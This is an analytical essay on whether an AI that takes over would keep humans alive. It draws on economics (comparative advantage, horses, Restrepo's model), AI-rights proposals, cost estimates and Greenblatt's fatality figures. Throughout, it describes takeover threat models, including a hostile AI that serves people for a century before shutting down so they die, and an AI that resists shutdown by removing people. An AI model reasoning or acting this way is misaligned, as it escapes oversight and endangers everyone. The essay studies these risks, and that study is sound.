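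A robot would need energy for computing as well as for moving. Growing the labourer's food takes about 370 square metres of maize. Solar panels covering half that area would supply around 5,000 watts day and night, after battery losses. If the robot's body used 500 watts, 4,500 would be left for computing. That is more than enough to match a human brain by the central estimate of the computing required, but not enough by the highest estimates.

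Making the robot also takes energy. If it takes 10,000 kWh, which is probably an overestimate for something the size of a person, diverting half of the power left for computing would be enough to make about two new robots a year. On energy alone, then, a robot could wear out every six months and still compete with a person who worked for 40 years. People stay useful mostly because they are skilled, easy to repair and already there.

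The comparison is closer in a rainforest, where trees would shade the panels, but a rainforest doesn't feed many people either. Groups that live by hunting and gathering usually number less than one person per square kilometre, and feeding more people means clearing forest for farms. An AI that wanted minerals from under a rainforest could cut down the trees and build a road, as mining companies do now. It might not need anything that could live in intact forest.

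Machines can also last a long time without repairs if their makers spend enough on them. NASA's Curiosity rover has worked on Mars for more than a decade with nobody there to fix it, which shows that surviving in a harsh place doesn't require a living body. But Curiosity cost about $2.5 billion and moves very slowly, so it doesn't refute Lee, who asked for robots that are affordable as well as durable.

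Much of the long tail exists because people do. An AI that had got rid of people wouldn't need hairdressers, school nurses or experts in local planning rules. It would still need ball bearings and industrial chemicals, and would have to solve the odd problems that come with making them, so its long tail would be shorter but wouldn't disappear.

### Living things other than people

Even if biology keeps an advantage, an AI could use living things other than humans. Lovelock's claim that machines will need living nature to keep the Earth cool therefore doesn't show that they will need people. Electronics can run at temperatures that would kill an animal, but Lovelock argued that a planet with oceans becomes destructively corrosive above about 50°C, so machines and living things need similar conditions.

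Plants and soil microbes cool the planet by speeding up the weathering of rock, which slowly removes carbon dioxide from the air. Some plankton also give off a gas that helps clouds form. An AI that relied on these processes would have reason to protect forests and oceans, particularly if its own industry was heating the planet. Cotra thinks a growing AI civilisation might face that problem.

People currently warm the planet by burning fuel and clearing forests, so if Lovelock was right that machines would need a cool planet, an AI might protect the Amazon from people. It might not need the Amazon forever, because it could cool the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere or move its industry into space.

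Living alternatives to human workers are still primitive. In 2020, American researchers built xenobots, clumps of frog cells less than a millimetre across that can move and heal themselves when cut. After an earthquake in Myanmar in 2025, rescuers from Singapore sent cockroaches carrying small electronic packs to search collapsed buildings. Neither could do a miner's job, but a cockroach finds its own way over rubble and needs very little food. Supporters claim the same kind of advantage for people.

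Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient before robots are good enough. A superintelligence could direct people and robots in laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post, she imagines AI eventually running inside something like bacteria, which would reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Nobody knows how to build these. Lee is much less confident than Cotra that intelligence alone would produce such inventions quickly.

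If Lee is right that some tasks need living tissue, an AI would have a strong reason to develop tissue designed for those tasks. Like brain tissue grown for computing, this tissue could lack whatever makes people expensive or dangerous to the AI.

### When the need ends

If AI killed everyone before it was self-sufficient, it would destroy itself too. Cotra notes, however, that AI might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. The need for human bodies is therefore a reason to expect people to survive for some time, but not to stay in charge.

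It could also support the kind of bargain that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which would probably last only until the AI could take over. Decades of friendly cooperation would therefore be weak evidence about what the AI would do after that point.

Stock describes how this might happen, though he doesn't believe it will. In his scenario, a hostile AI spends a century serving people and working with them to build robots that can do every human job. Then it switches itself off. People who no longer know how to grow food or live without power mostly die within months, and the AI restarts with its machines nearly undamaged. The plan requires people's help until the shutdown.

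An AI might get rid of people while they were still useful. In the earlier example, machines could make 40 chips a day alone and 100 with human help. If output doubled every year, falling from 100 to 40 would set the AI back by about 16 months. An AI with plans for the next million years might accept that delay to be rid of anyone who could switch it off. If it saw little danger from people, it would do better to keep them at work until their upkeep used more than their work added.

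People have some influence over how long AI will need human bodies. Cotra's definition depends on what machinery AI controls, so an AI that could run power stations would still need people as long as people kept running them. But she expects companies to automate as soon as they can, because it will be faster and cheaper. A chip company that kept its human technicians as a safeguard for humanity would pay the full cost of a protection that everyone, including its competitors, would share.

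## Whether trade would keep useful humans alive

Even if robots could do every job technicians do now, an AI might gain by leaving some of the work to people, because its own time could be worth more elsewhere. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Several economists use it to argue that people could still have well-paid work once AI is better at everything. The principle is sound, but it is about who should do which job and doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on.

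### Why the better producer still trades

Suppose that in an hour an AI can either design 100 machine parts or inspect 50 finished ones, while a person can either design 1 or inspect 5. The AI is 100 times as fast at designing and 10 times as fast at inspecting.

The AI could produce 100 designs in the time it takes to do 50 inspections, so it gives up 2 designs for each inspection it does. The person gives up only 0.2. Both sides gain if the person inspects and the AI gives them between 0.2 and 2 designs per inspection. At a rate of 1 design per inspection, a person who inspects for an hour gets 5 designs instead of the 1 they could have made alone. The AI gives up those 5 designs but saves enough time to make 10.

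This remains true no matter how good the AI becomes. If it were a thousand times faster at both tasks, it would still give up 2 designs for each inspection it did.

However, the AI could do those 5 inspections itself in a tenth of an hour. The person needs land, energy and materials, which the AI could use to run more copies of itself. If the resources that support an hour of human work could run the AI for more than a tenth of an hour, the AI would gain by replacing the person. If they could run it for a whole hour, the AI could do the same 5 inspections and also produce 90 designs, so the person couldn't compete even by working without wages.

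In general, the AI gains from keeping the person only if premise 2 of the usefulness argument, $S>U+D$, holds. The substitute ($S$), the upkeep ($U$) and the danger ($D$) are now measured in AI-hours, and $S$ is 0.1 in the example. Comparative advantage means that people always have something to trade, but it doesn't limit $U$ or $D$.

A rough calculation gives a sense of $U$. The land that grows food for someone doing light work could supply around 2,600 watts continuously if solar panels covered half of it. The person works perhaps 2,000 hours a year but needs the land all year, so each hour of work uses land that could have supplied about 11 kWh. On energy alone, the person is worth keeping only if a machine would need more than 11 kWh to do the same 5 inspections. A current chip would need about 0.14 kWh to match a human brain for an hour by Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's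 computing, and 14 kWh by his highest. The person is therefore worth keeping only near the top of that range, although this leaves out the energy needed to build the machine and to raise the person.

### What Ricardo's result assumes

Ricardo's result depends on conditions that hold fairly well for two countries. Both go on existing whether or not they trade, each respects the other's property, and they can deal with each other with little difficulty. None of these conditions is certain for people and a very capable AI.

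Horses show what can happen when producers are kept alive only if their work covers the cost of keeping them. The number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, according to figures from the economic historian Gregory Clark that Sotala and Yampolskiy quote. The horses still had a comparative advantage in something. Clark points out that there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed, let alone for breeding more.

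The number of workers on each side is also fixed in Ricardo's example. Raising a new human worker takes about twenty years, but starting another copy of an AI may take minutes. If people were slightly better value at some task, an AI could make more copies of itself until they no longer were. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an AI might get rid of its human trading partners and replace them with better ones.

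The assumption about property matters even more. In Ricardo's example, either country can refuse to trade and live on what it makes. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never had that choice. It imagines a dictator of England who has conquered Portugal. He would still want each country to do the work it is comparatively good at, but he would decide whether the Portuguese gained anything. Comparative advantage could therefore guide an AI in assigning work to people without giving it any reason to pay them.

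Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that, to the Europeans who conquered the Americas, Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* partly defends Ricardo, because Europeans could have become richer by trading peacefully. But they might have become richer still by taking the land, and a conqueror can sometimes take both the land and the labour.

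In the example of designs and inspections, trade saves the AI at most 9 designs per hour of human work, if it pays the lowest price the person would accept. If the resources that support the person could run the AI for an hour, seizing them would give the AI 90 designs, even after it did the inspections itself.

An AI could also leave people with almost nothing without breaking any property law. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that it might sell them addictive products or talk them into one bad deal after another.

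Finally, dealing with people takes time. In the example, the person saves the AI six minutes, so the AI gains nothing if it spends six minutes explaining the job and checking the results. Trade also saves less AI time as the AI gets faster, even though the ratio that makes trade worthwhile stays the same. If the AI worked a thousand times faster, the same five inspections would save it about a third of a second, and it might need longer than that just to read the inspector's report.

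### Two questions about the same trade

Economists who write about AI and work mostly ask whether people could earn a living if their property were secure, rather than whether an AI that could seize everything would trade with them. Both answers depend on whether people's work is worth more than their upkeep, but the consequences differ.

| | People's work is worth more than their upkeep | Their upkeep is worth more |
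|---|---|---|
| Property is secure | People can live on their wages | People need another income, such as rent or public support |
| AI can seize everything | AI gains by keeping workers, on its own terms | AI gains by using the upkeep for something else |

Even if property is secure, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a living. Dillon notes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that no law of economics ensures a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks and earn a fraction of today's wages.

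People with only their labour to sell would struggle to earn enough to live on, but those who owned land or shares in AI companies could still do very well. If the resources needed to support one person could power an hour of AI work, someone who owned enough land to support ten people could live on a tenth of it and rent out the rest. These owners would lose their work but not their lives, and they might keep their control over the future.

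### If AI is short of computing power

The economist Noah Smith has made the best-known case that people could keep good jobs. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) argues that this depends on what limits each producer. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary because his own time is limited. An AI can copy itself, but every copy needs computing power, which human labor doesn't require.

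Smith gives the example of an AI that can use the same computing power to produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same appointment. The AI is five times better at medicine, but it makes sense for the human to see the patient so that the AI can do the engineering.

When readers objected that computing would become extremely cheap, Smith replied that the supply would still be finite. A richer society would also find more valuable uses for computing, so the opportunity cost of using it for medicine would rise.

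Smith in effect argues that $U$ may be close to zero. If an AI has plenty of land and energy but can't get enough chips, starving the doctor won't give it another chip. But if the resources that keep her alive could supply more than a tenth of the computing in his example, the AI could use that computing to produce more than the $200 she produces.

Smith accepts that people would be in danger if AI were short of something they also need. He notes that feed became cheaper while horses were disappearing. City land for stables and the time people spent looking after horses became too expensive. Energy could also become too expensive for people, since AI needs it too. Richer buyers have outbid local people before. For example, farming companies take most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short.

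He is optimistic mainly because chips are hard to make for reasons that have little to do with energy. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the price of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. This is a good reason to think people will remain worth employing for a while. It is weaker over the long run, because a self-sufficient AI could use land, energy and materials to build more chip factories. It could then still turn the resources that support humans into computing power, only more slowly.

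In 2026 Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* with a clarification that the economic danger is really AI taking too much of the land and energy people need, rather than taking every job. He therefore favours some legal limit on what data centres can use. That seems sensible, but such a law would protect people only as long as governments could enforce it.

### A limit on what human work is worth

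Smith thinks wages could keep rising as AI makes society richer, so that people might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Restrepo (2025) reaches a different conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*, which models an economy where AI can do any job given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit.

For each kind of work, let $L$ be the amount that people do, $Q$ the computing that AI uses for it, and $\alpha$ the computing needed to replace one unit of human work. The total amount of work done is

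$$X=L+\frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its price rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production and logistics as examples. Other work is supplementary, such as crafts or hospitality, and the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. He proves that AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. From then on, a person who does one unit of it saves $\alpha$ units of computing. If each unit of computing adds $A$ to output, that person's wage is

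$$W=A\alpha$$

Nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Supplementary work that people still do by themselves pays less than that, since employers would otherwise automate it too.

This limit also appears in the example of designs and inspections. Once there is far more AI than human labour, people can't do all the inspections the economy needs, so AI does some of them. An inspection then trades for 2 designs, the number the AI could make in the time it takes to do one inspection. A person therefore earns at most 10 designs an hour, however large the AI economy becomes.

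At that price, people get all the gains from trade, because the AI could do the inspections itself for the same cost. Workers benefit if their property is secure, but the usefulness argument is weaker because the AI would lose almost nothing by ending the trade. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in his model "we would not be missed".

Workers' share of total income also falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to $10^{18}$ operations per second for a brain, and $10^{54}$ for all the computing that might eventually exist. Eight billion brains would supply less than one part in $10^{26}$ of that total.

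In Restrepo's model, though, competition keeps total wages at least as high as they were before AI, because if AI made workers worse off, they could set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. This works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo concedes that it fails if people in the zone have to compete with AI for land or energy, but he expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and income from land combined would still rise, and that people own the land. They would benefit from that income only if they could keep the land.

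People could fare badly on the way to that point. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) compares a world where human tasks can be arbitrarily complex with one where their complexity has a maximum. A maximum seems plausible because the brain's computing is finite, and in that case AI takes over every task within a finite time. In Smith's summary of the results, wages fall suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task. Until then, people's work makes the machines more valuable, but afterwards it only replaces some of what the machines do.

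Two other papers describe bottlenecks that might keep people valuable for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions to allow for physical tasks that need enormous amounts of computing. People could keep those tasks for a long time, or indefinitely if the supply of computing stopped growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is people's ability to check what AI produces. Adding AI workers without enough human oversight would create output that looks useful but damages the economy. That could be a lasting reason to employ people in an economy that serves human customers. But an indifferent AI would want to check its work against its own goals, and it isn't obvious why it would need people for that.

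### Whether people are like horses

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, argues that AI is unlikely to replace people the way engines replaced horses. He thinks engines were better than horses by about the same margin at every job horses did. AI's advantage over people is much less even, since it might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. This means AI and people aren't perfect substitutes, which economists define as workers who can replace each other at the same rate in every task. Adding AI should therefore let both specialise and make people more productive.

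Tabarrok adds that people can use new technology, while a horse can't drive a tractor. People also own the AI and would spend some of the profits on goods and services that other people provide.

AI and people aren't perfect substitutes, but that alone doesn't protect anyone's job. If an AI is 100 times as fast as a person at one task and 10 times as fast at another, replacing the person still increases output once the resources that support an hour of the person's work could run the AI for more than a tenth of an hour. Horses and engines weren't perfect substitutes either. Engines replaced most horses even though horses could find their own food, heal their own injuries and reproduce.

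His point about technology is stronger. Food is far cheaper than it used to be, but farmers still make a living because machines let each of them grow much more. This only works if the farmer adds something to the machine, and a tractor that drives itself and plans the planting may work better without anyone in the cab.

Tabarrok also points to the past three centuries, when trade and population growth exposed low-skilled workers to competition from vastly more people, many of them better at every job. Their incomes still rose, which is good evidence that competition from more capable workers doesn't have to make anyone poor. But those competitors were human and needed about as much food and land as the workers they competed with, so the evidence may not apply to an AI that needed a hundredth as much. Tabarrok doesn't claim that rising wages are guaranteed. He worries most about robots with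 roughly human intelligence that take many jobs without adding much to technology or incomes.

Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, takes "humans become horses" to mean that demand for human labour falls to zero. For that to happen, nobody could buy anything with a person anywhere in its supply chain. A cup of coffee, for instance, would have to involve no barista, roaster, lorry driver or farmer. When AI makes one product cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, which could involve a lot of human labour.

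Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy, and people spend the other 15% on things like elder care and live performance. If at least 30% of that spending pays for human labour, labour's share of the economy is at least

$$0.15\times0.30=0.045$$

or 4.5%. This could be worth a lot in a rich economy. If workers get 60% of income today, they would earn as much in total from 4.5% once the economy was about 13 times as large.

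Albrecht has some evidence that spending moves this way. As manufacturing became cheaper, Americans shifted their spending towards services, which pay workers a larger share of their revenue. American industries that buy the most software pay workers 67% of the value they add, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. In an experiment he cites, making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44% if a person had made it but only 21% if AI had.

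The economist Philip Trammell is less optimistic about this because AI may keep inventing products that compete with human-made ones, as new soft drinks reduced original Coca-Cola's share of the American market from half to less than a fifth. Albrecht takes this seriously but doubts it would happen to every kind of human work at once.

Albrecht is probably right that demand for human labour won't fall to zero, but demand for horses didn't either. By his own figures, the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, so their numbers grew for decades after the railways arrived. In 1960 there were still about three million farm horses and mules. The population collapsed because most horses were no longer worth the cost of keeping, even though some demand remained. Albrecht's evidence also comes from human customers, who could no longer support anyone by buying handmade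 things if an AI had taken their money.

### Making trade safer than conflict

If an AI could take people's property, it would need some reason not to. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI legal rights to make humans safer. Under current law, a company can switch off or retrain any AI it owns. An AI with different goals therefore has little to lose by fighting back, and people who expect it to fight have reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with the following illustrative payoffs.

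| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty wouldn't solve it, because the winner of a war could ignore any court that tried to enforce the treaty.

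Courts can enforce small bargains, however. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their property. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, both sides have 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, slightly more than either could get by destroying the other, and every further exchange adds to the advantage of peace.

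This result depends on the assumption that the winner of a war earns nothing from what it seizes. If the AI could invest its 5,000 and earn 0.06% per round, it would also gain 3 each round, and peaceful trade would never catch up. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less. They say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before peace became the better choice. But if each round counts for 0.06% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth no more than 5,000, and with heavier discounting it is worth less.

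Evidence from human societies suggests that trade can reduce conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trade. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could make cheaper workers in minutes to replace the other.

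Salib and Goldstein say their proposal to give AI legal rights works in the long run only if human labour remains valuable to AI. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as it can. If it is short of chips, it could gain by hiring people to maintain its servers and paying them with medical discoveries. If it is short of energy, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, and legal rights can't change which of the two it is short of.

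The rights could reduce the danger term $D$ even if they didn't make people more useful. An AI that could own property and expect to keep it would have less to fear from people and something to lose by attacking them. This matters most for an AI that might lose a war, since a superintelligence sure of winning would have less reason to care what human courts could offer it.

The economist Robin Hanson would rely on property law to protect people even if they were no longer useful. Sotala and Yampolskiy report his view that AIs' goals matter less than whether AIs are law-abiding enough to respect human property. Society already lets retired people keep their savings, although younger people could band together and take them. Humanity might retire in the same way and live on a small fraction of the world's wealth.

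The comparison isn't exact, because younger people expect to grow old and many love their parents, while an AI will never become human. A group of AIs might still leave human property alone if the weaker ones feared that their own would be taken next, but they could also agree on a rule that protected only AIs.

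## How little it would cost to spare humans, and whether an AI would pay

People who couldn't trade with an AI or enforce their property rights might still survive if sparing them took almost none of its resources. A landowner with a vast estate might let a hermit stay in one of the huts for the slightest reason. Similarly, an AI that controlled a galaxy might spare people because it cared about them slightly, or because there was a slim chance that they would turn out to be useful.

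### The price in sunlight, matter and time

A superintelligence might eventually surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would leave Earth in the dark. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. Earth is a disc of radius $r$ at a distance $d$ from the Sun, so the gap would cost the AI this share of the Sun's light:

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2}=\frac{(6.4\times10^6)^2}{4\,(1.5\times10^{11})^2}\approx4.5\times10^{-10}$$

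That is about one part in 2.2 billion. Keeping only the people alive would take far less. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* (If Anyone Builds It) puts the need at 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people. This is roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but it counts only the energy in the food, not the sunlight needed to grow it. If the food were maize, and the fields stored 0.3% of their sunlight as grain, growing it would take about 0.15% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

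In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) estimates how much matter it would take to house humanity in space. He assumes 10 tonnes of space station per person, or about 100 billion tonnes in total. Earth weighs 60 billion times as much and makes up only about half of the easily reachable solid material in the inner solar system, so the station would use about one part in 100 billion of that material. Turchin calls this the price of human atoms, but nearly all of the matter is for living space, since human bodies weigh less than a hundredth as much.

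An AI that spared humans might lose more through delay than through giving up sunlight or matter. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects an AI's growing industry to make Earth uninhabitable, perhaps by boiling the oceans. To save people, the AI would have to slow down while it moved them into shelters. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year.

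A delay matters to an AI that wants to settle as many galaxies as possible, because the expansion of space carries some of them out of reach every year. Something that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about $R=16.5$ billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year per year, and volume depends on the cube of distance, so a delay of $t$ years loses a share of roughly

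$$\frac{3t}{R}$$

of everything within reach. A year's delay costs about 1.8 ten-billionths and a month's delay about 1.5 hundred-billionths, which fits Greenblatt's figure of well under a billionth.

| What the AI preserves | Main cost | Share of the AI's eventual resources |
|---|---|---|
| The living Earth | Doing more of its growth in space, which probably delays it by less than a year | Under a billionth |
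| People in shelters | A delay of probably less than a month | Well under a billionth |
| People only as uploads | Scanning their brains | Near a trillionth |

Greenblatt later added that scanning everyone might take about as long as sheltering them, so uploading may save less than the table indicates. Once the delay was over, the AI could give people a star and part with less than $10^{-20}$ of what it owned.

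An AI that spared people would also have to stop them from building a rival AI. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that taking people apart would be easier than watching them forever. In the discussion of the post, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using few resources compared with what people consume. If he is right, the danger term $D$ would also be tiny for an AI that was already secure.

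These are all shares of what an AI might own in the distant future. An AI that had just taken over would own only what is on Earth, so the same shelters would take a much larger share of its resources. Building them could also put it behind its rivals. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares, points out that moving a few days faster would gain AIs as a group almost nothing but could win one of them a war. If two AIs were each doubling their industry every month, one that paused for a month to build shelters would end up with half as much industry as the other.

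### Why a cheap favour can still be refused

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares leaving a gap in the solar collectors for Earth's sunlight to Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, giving a stranger $77. Earth's share of the Sun's light is about the same as $77 out of Arnault's $170 billion fortune. He could easily afford the gift, but he probably wouldn't make it, because he has no particular wish to.

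Readers objected that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. One added that humanity would only be asking to keep what it already has, which is more sympathetic than asking for cash. Yudkowsky answered that he was making a much narrower point, that a powerful mind won't give up even a small share of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. Arnault's donations don't contradict this, because he gives to causes that interest him.

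Yudkowsky's point seems unanswerable if the AI is truly indifferent to humans. But the comparison with Arnault also shows how much depends on that condition, since rich people often do take a slight interest in strangers.

Another reader pointed out that humans might not be the only ones with a claim. For example, the AI might descend from a hundred earlier models that also helped create it, each with a similar claim to a planet. If the AI gave a billionth of its wealth to each claimant, it could provide for at most a billion of them. That could still easily include humanity unless the AI counted a great many claims as equal.

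Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. His simplest answer is that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that keeps working on hard problems, and a single ambitious system is enough to block the Sun. This is a reasonable argument about what companies will try to build, but working persistently on an assigned task isn't the same as wanting all the sunlight.

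### How slight is slight caring?

Christiano thinks complete indifference to humans is less likely than Soares does. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on many minor concerns, such as protecting landscapes they will never visit or showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to form in a similarly messy way, so it could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it.

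Soares replied that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. He also noted that people who preserve nature might make deep changes to it, for example to prevent wild animals suffering. Similarly, an AI with a slight fondness for something like humans might build an improved imitation and let the originals die.

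Even if an AI cares about the people alive now, the size of the universe is a problem. One of Greenblatt's readers objected that a billionth of the cosmos might still be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. The reader argued that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples.

The disagreement is about what kind of caring an AI would have. Suppose sparing people costs a share $c$ of the AI's eventual resources $R$. If the AI values their survival as much as some fixed amount of resources $w$, it spares them only when

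$$w>cR$$

A bigger universe makes this condition harder to satisfy. But if the AI is willing to give up a fixed share $s$ of its resources, it spares humans when $s>c$, regardless of the universe's size.

An example from a comment on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* can test the first kind of caring. The commenter imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and values a star at 1,000, so eight billion deaths are as bad as losing 8 million stars. If the reachable universe contains 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, delaying expansion by even a month would lose the AI about 30 billion stars, nearly 4,000 times as many. It would therefore let everyone die, although the commenter expected it to slow its expansion to save them.

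Greenblatt answered that he had meant the second kind, caring enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources even after learning how much they could achieve. He agrees that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. But he thinks people care in this second way all the time. Even someone who tries to do as much total good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Another reader thought this was a human quirk that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Nobody has a good way to settle this yet. AI systems learn from text by people who have the quirk, which is some reason to expect them to have it too. But a system may lose it when developers train it to get the most out of every resource.

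### Greenblatt's estimate

If misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, Greenblatt expects that about 50% of people would die on average, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. These estimates come from what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. He counts it as death if an AI rewires someone's mind beyond recognition, or uploads someone who would object even after thinking it over.

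He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. But there is perhaps a 20% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be impatient, so that a month's delay seemed expensive. They might be racing one another. Or they might simply never get round to it, as human organisations often neglect tiny priorities that have nothing to do with their main business. Together, these figures give

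$$0.85\times0.80\approx0.7$$

or a 70% chance that a slight reason exists and is enough. He also sees a 30% chance that the AIs would care a good deal more, which raises the total a little.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of industry | 15% | 30% of people die on average |
| AI wants to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
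| Taking power or holding on to it | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The last row assumes that industry hasn't already killed everyone. The causes overlap, so you can't just add their averages. Greenblatt's combined estimate is a 25% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, an average death toll of about 35% of people. Since $0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx0.51$, about half of all people die on average.

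He later became somewhat more pessimistic, and in the comments put the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35% and the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. The commenter with the example about stars was far more pessimistic about the first step, and put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15%, even after including every kind of reward. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% would leave only about a 12% chance that a slight reason saved people from industry. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the chance that an AI would care at all, which neither of them can measure.

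In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. He thinks an outcome in which only some people die is unlikely, because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and the AI would then have a reason to kill them. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but roughly half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board.

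Levin's point about resistance is strongest if AIs take control gradually or only partly succeed. In Greenblatt's scenario, the AIs already hold effectively all power when the heavy industry begins, so resistance might not threaten them much. Greenblatt's 50% is also an average, which could come mostly from cases in which nearly everyone lives or nearly everyone dies.

### Payment from someone far away

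Greenblatt weighs outside rewards and an AI's own kindness at about 60 to 40 as reasons to spare humans. The simplest case of an outside reward involves an AI that expects to meet aliens. If some of them would pay for living humans, or would distrust an AI that had killed its creators, keeping people alive could be a good investment. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared this to storing a work of art for a dollar a year in case a collector turns up.

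Others have proposed *acausal trade*, a bargain between parties who can never communicate but can predict each other's choices. Suppose people in some unreachable part of reality have built an AI that shares their values. They might use some of their resources to make paperclips on behalf of any paperclip-loving AI that they predict would spare its own humans. If our AI wants paperclips and can predict this, it gets more of them by being the kind of AI that spares people.

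Turchin describes a third proposal, which Rolf Nelson published in 2007. Nelson promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, he would ask it to simulate the hostile AIs that might have existed instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI then couldn't be sure that it wasn't simulated. In a version Christiano suggests, the simulators give real resources to AIs that behave kindly after they seem to have won.

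The sums involved can be very small. If an AI thinks there is a small probability $p$ that it is in such a test, and the reward is worth a share $q$ of what it would own if its world were real, it gains by sparing people when roughly

$$pq>c$$

If the chance of a test is one in a thousand and the reward is one millionth, $pq$ is a billionth, which is over 60 times the loss from a month's delay.

This is like Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven makes belief in God worthwhile. It has the same weakness, because other simulators might reward the opposite behaviour and other buyers might want something else. One of Greenblatt's critics suggested that some aliens would prefer humans frozen in their original state to humans whose culture had drifted for a million years in a shelter. A stored copy would also let the AI rebuild the people later for a buyer who wanted them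 alive.

Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider about as bad as death. That seems reasonable if the bidders care about humans, but less so if they are only curious. He also accepts that distant bargains may not influence an AI. Soares has found at least one theory of this kind to be "mumbo-jumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require the AI to care about humans, but it does require the AI to take very speculative reasoning seriously.

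### Killing now or waiting

Turchin wrote his letter for an AI that is already out of control. He gives it around 40 arguments for sparing people, in case one works, and estimates that the letter has about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer. Several of the arguments are about usefulness, and the best of these is about mistakes that an AI can't undo.

An AI that spares people can still kill them later, but killing them would be hard to reverse, so Turchin advises it to wait at least until it has finished improving itself and exploring the universe. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of later finding a use for people worth a thousandth of everything it owns. Keeping them would then be worth a billionth of its resources on average, again far more than it would lose from a month's delay.

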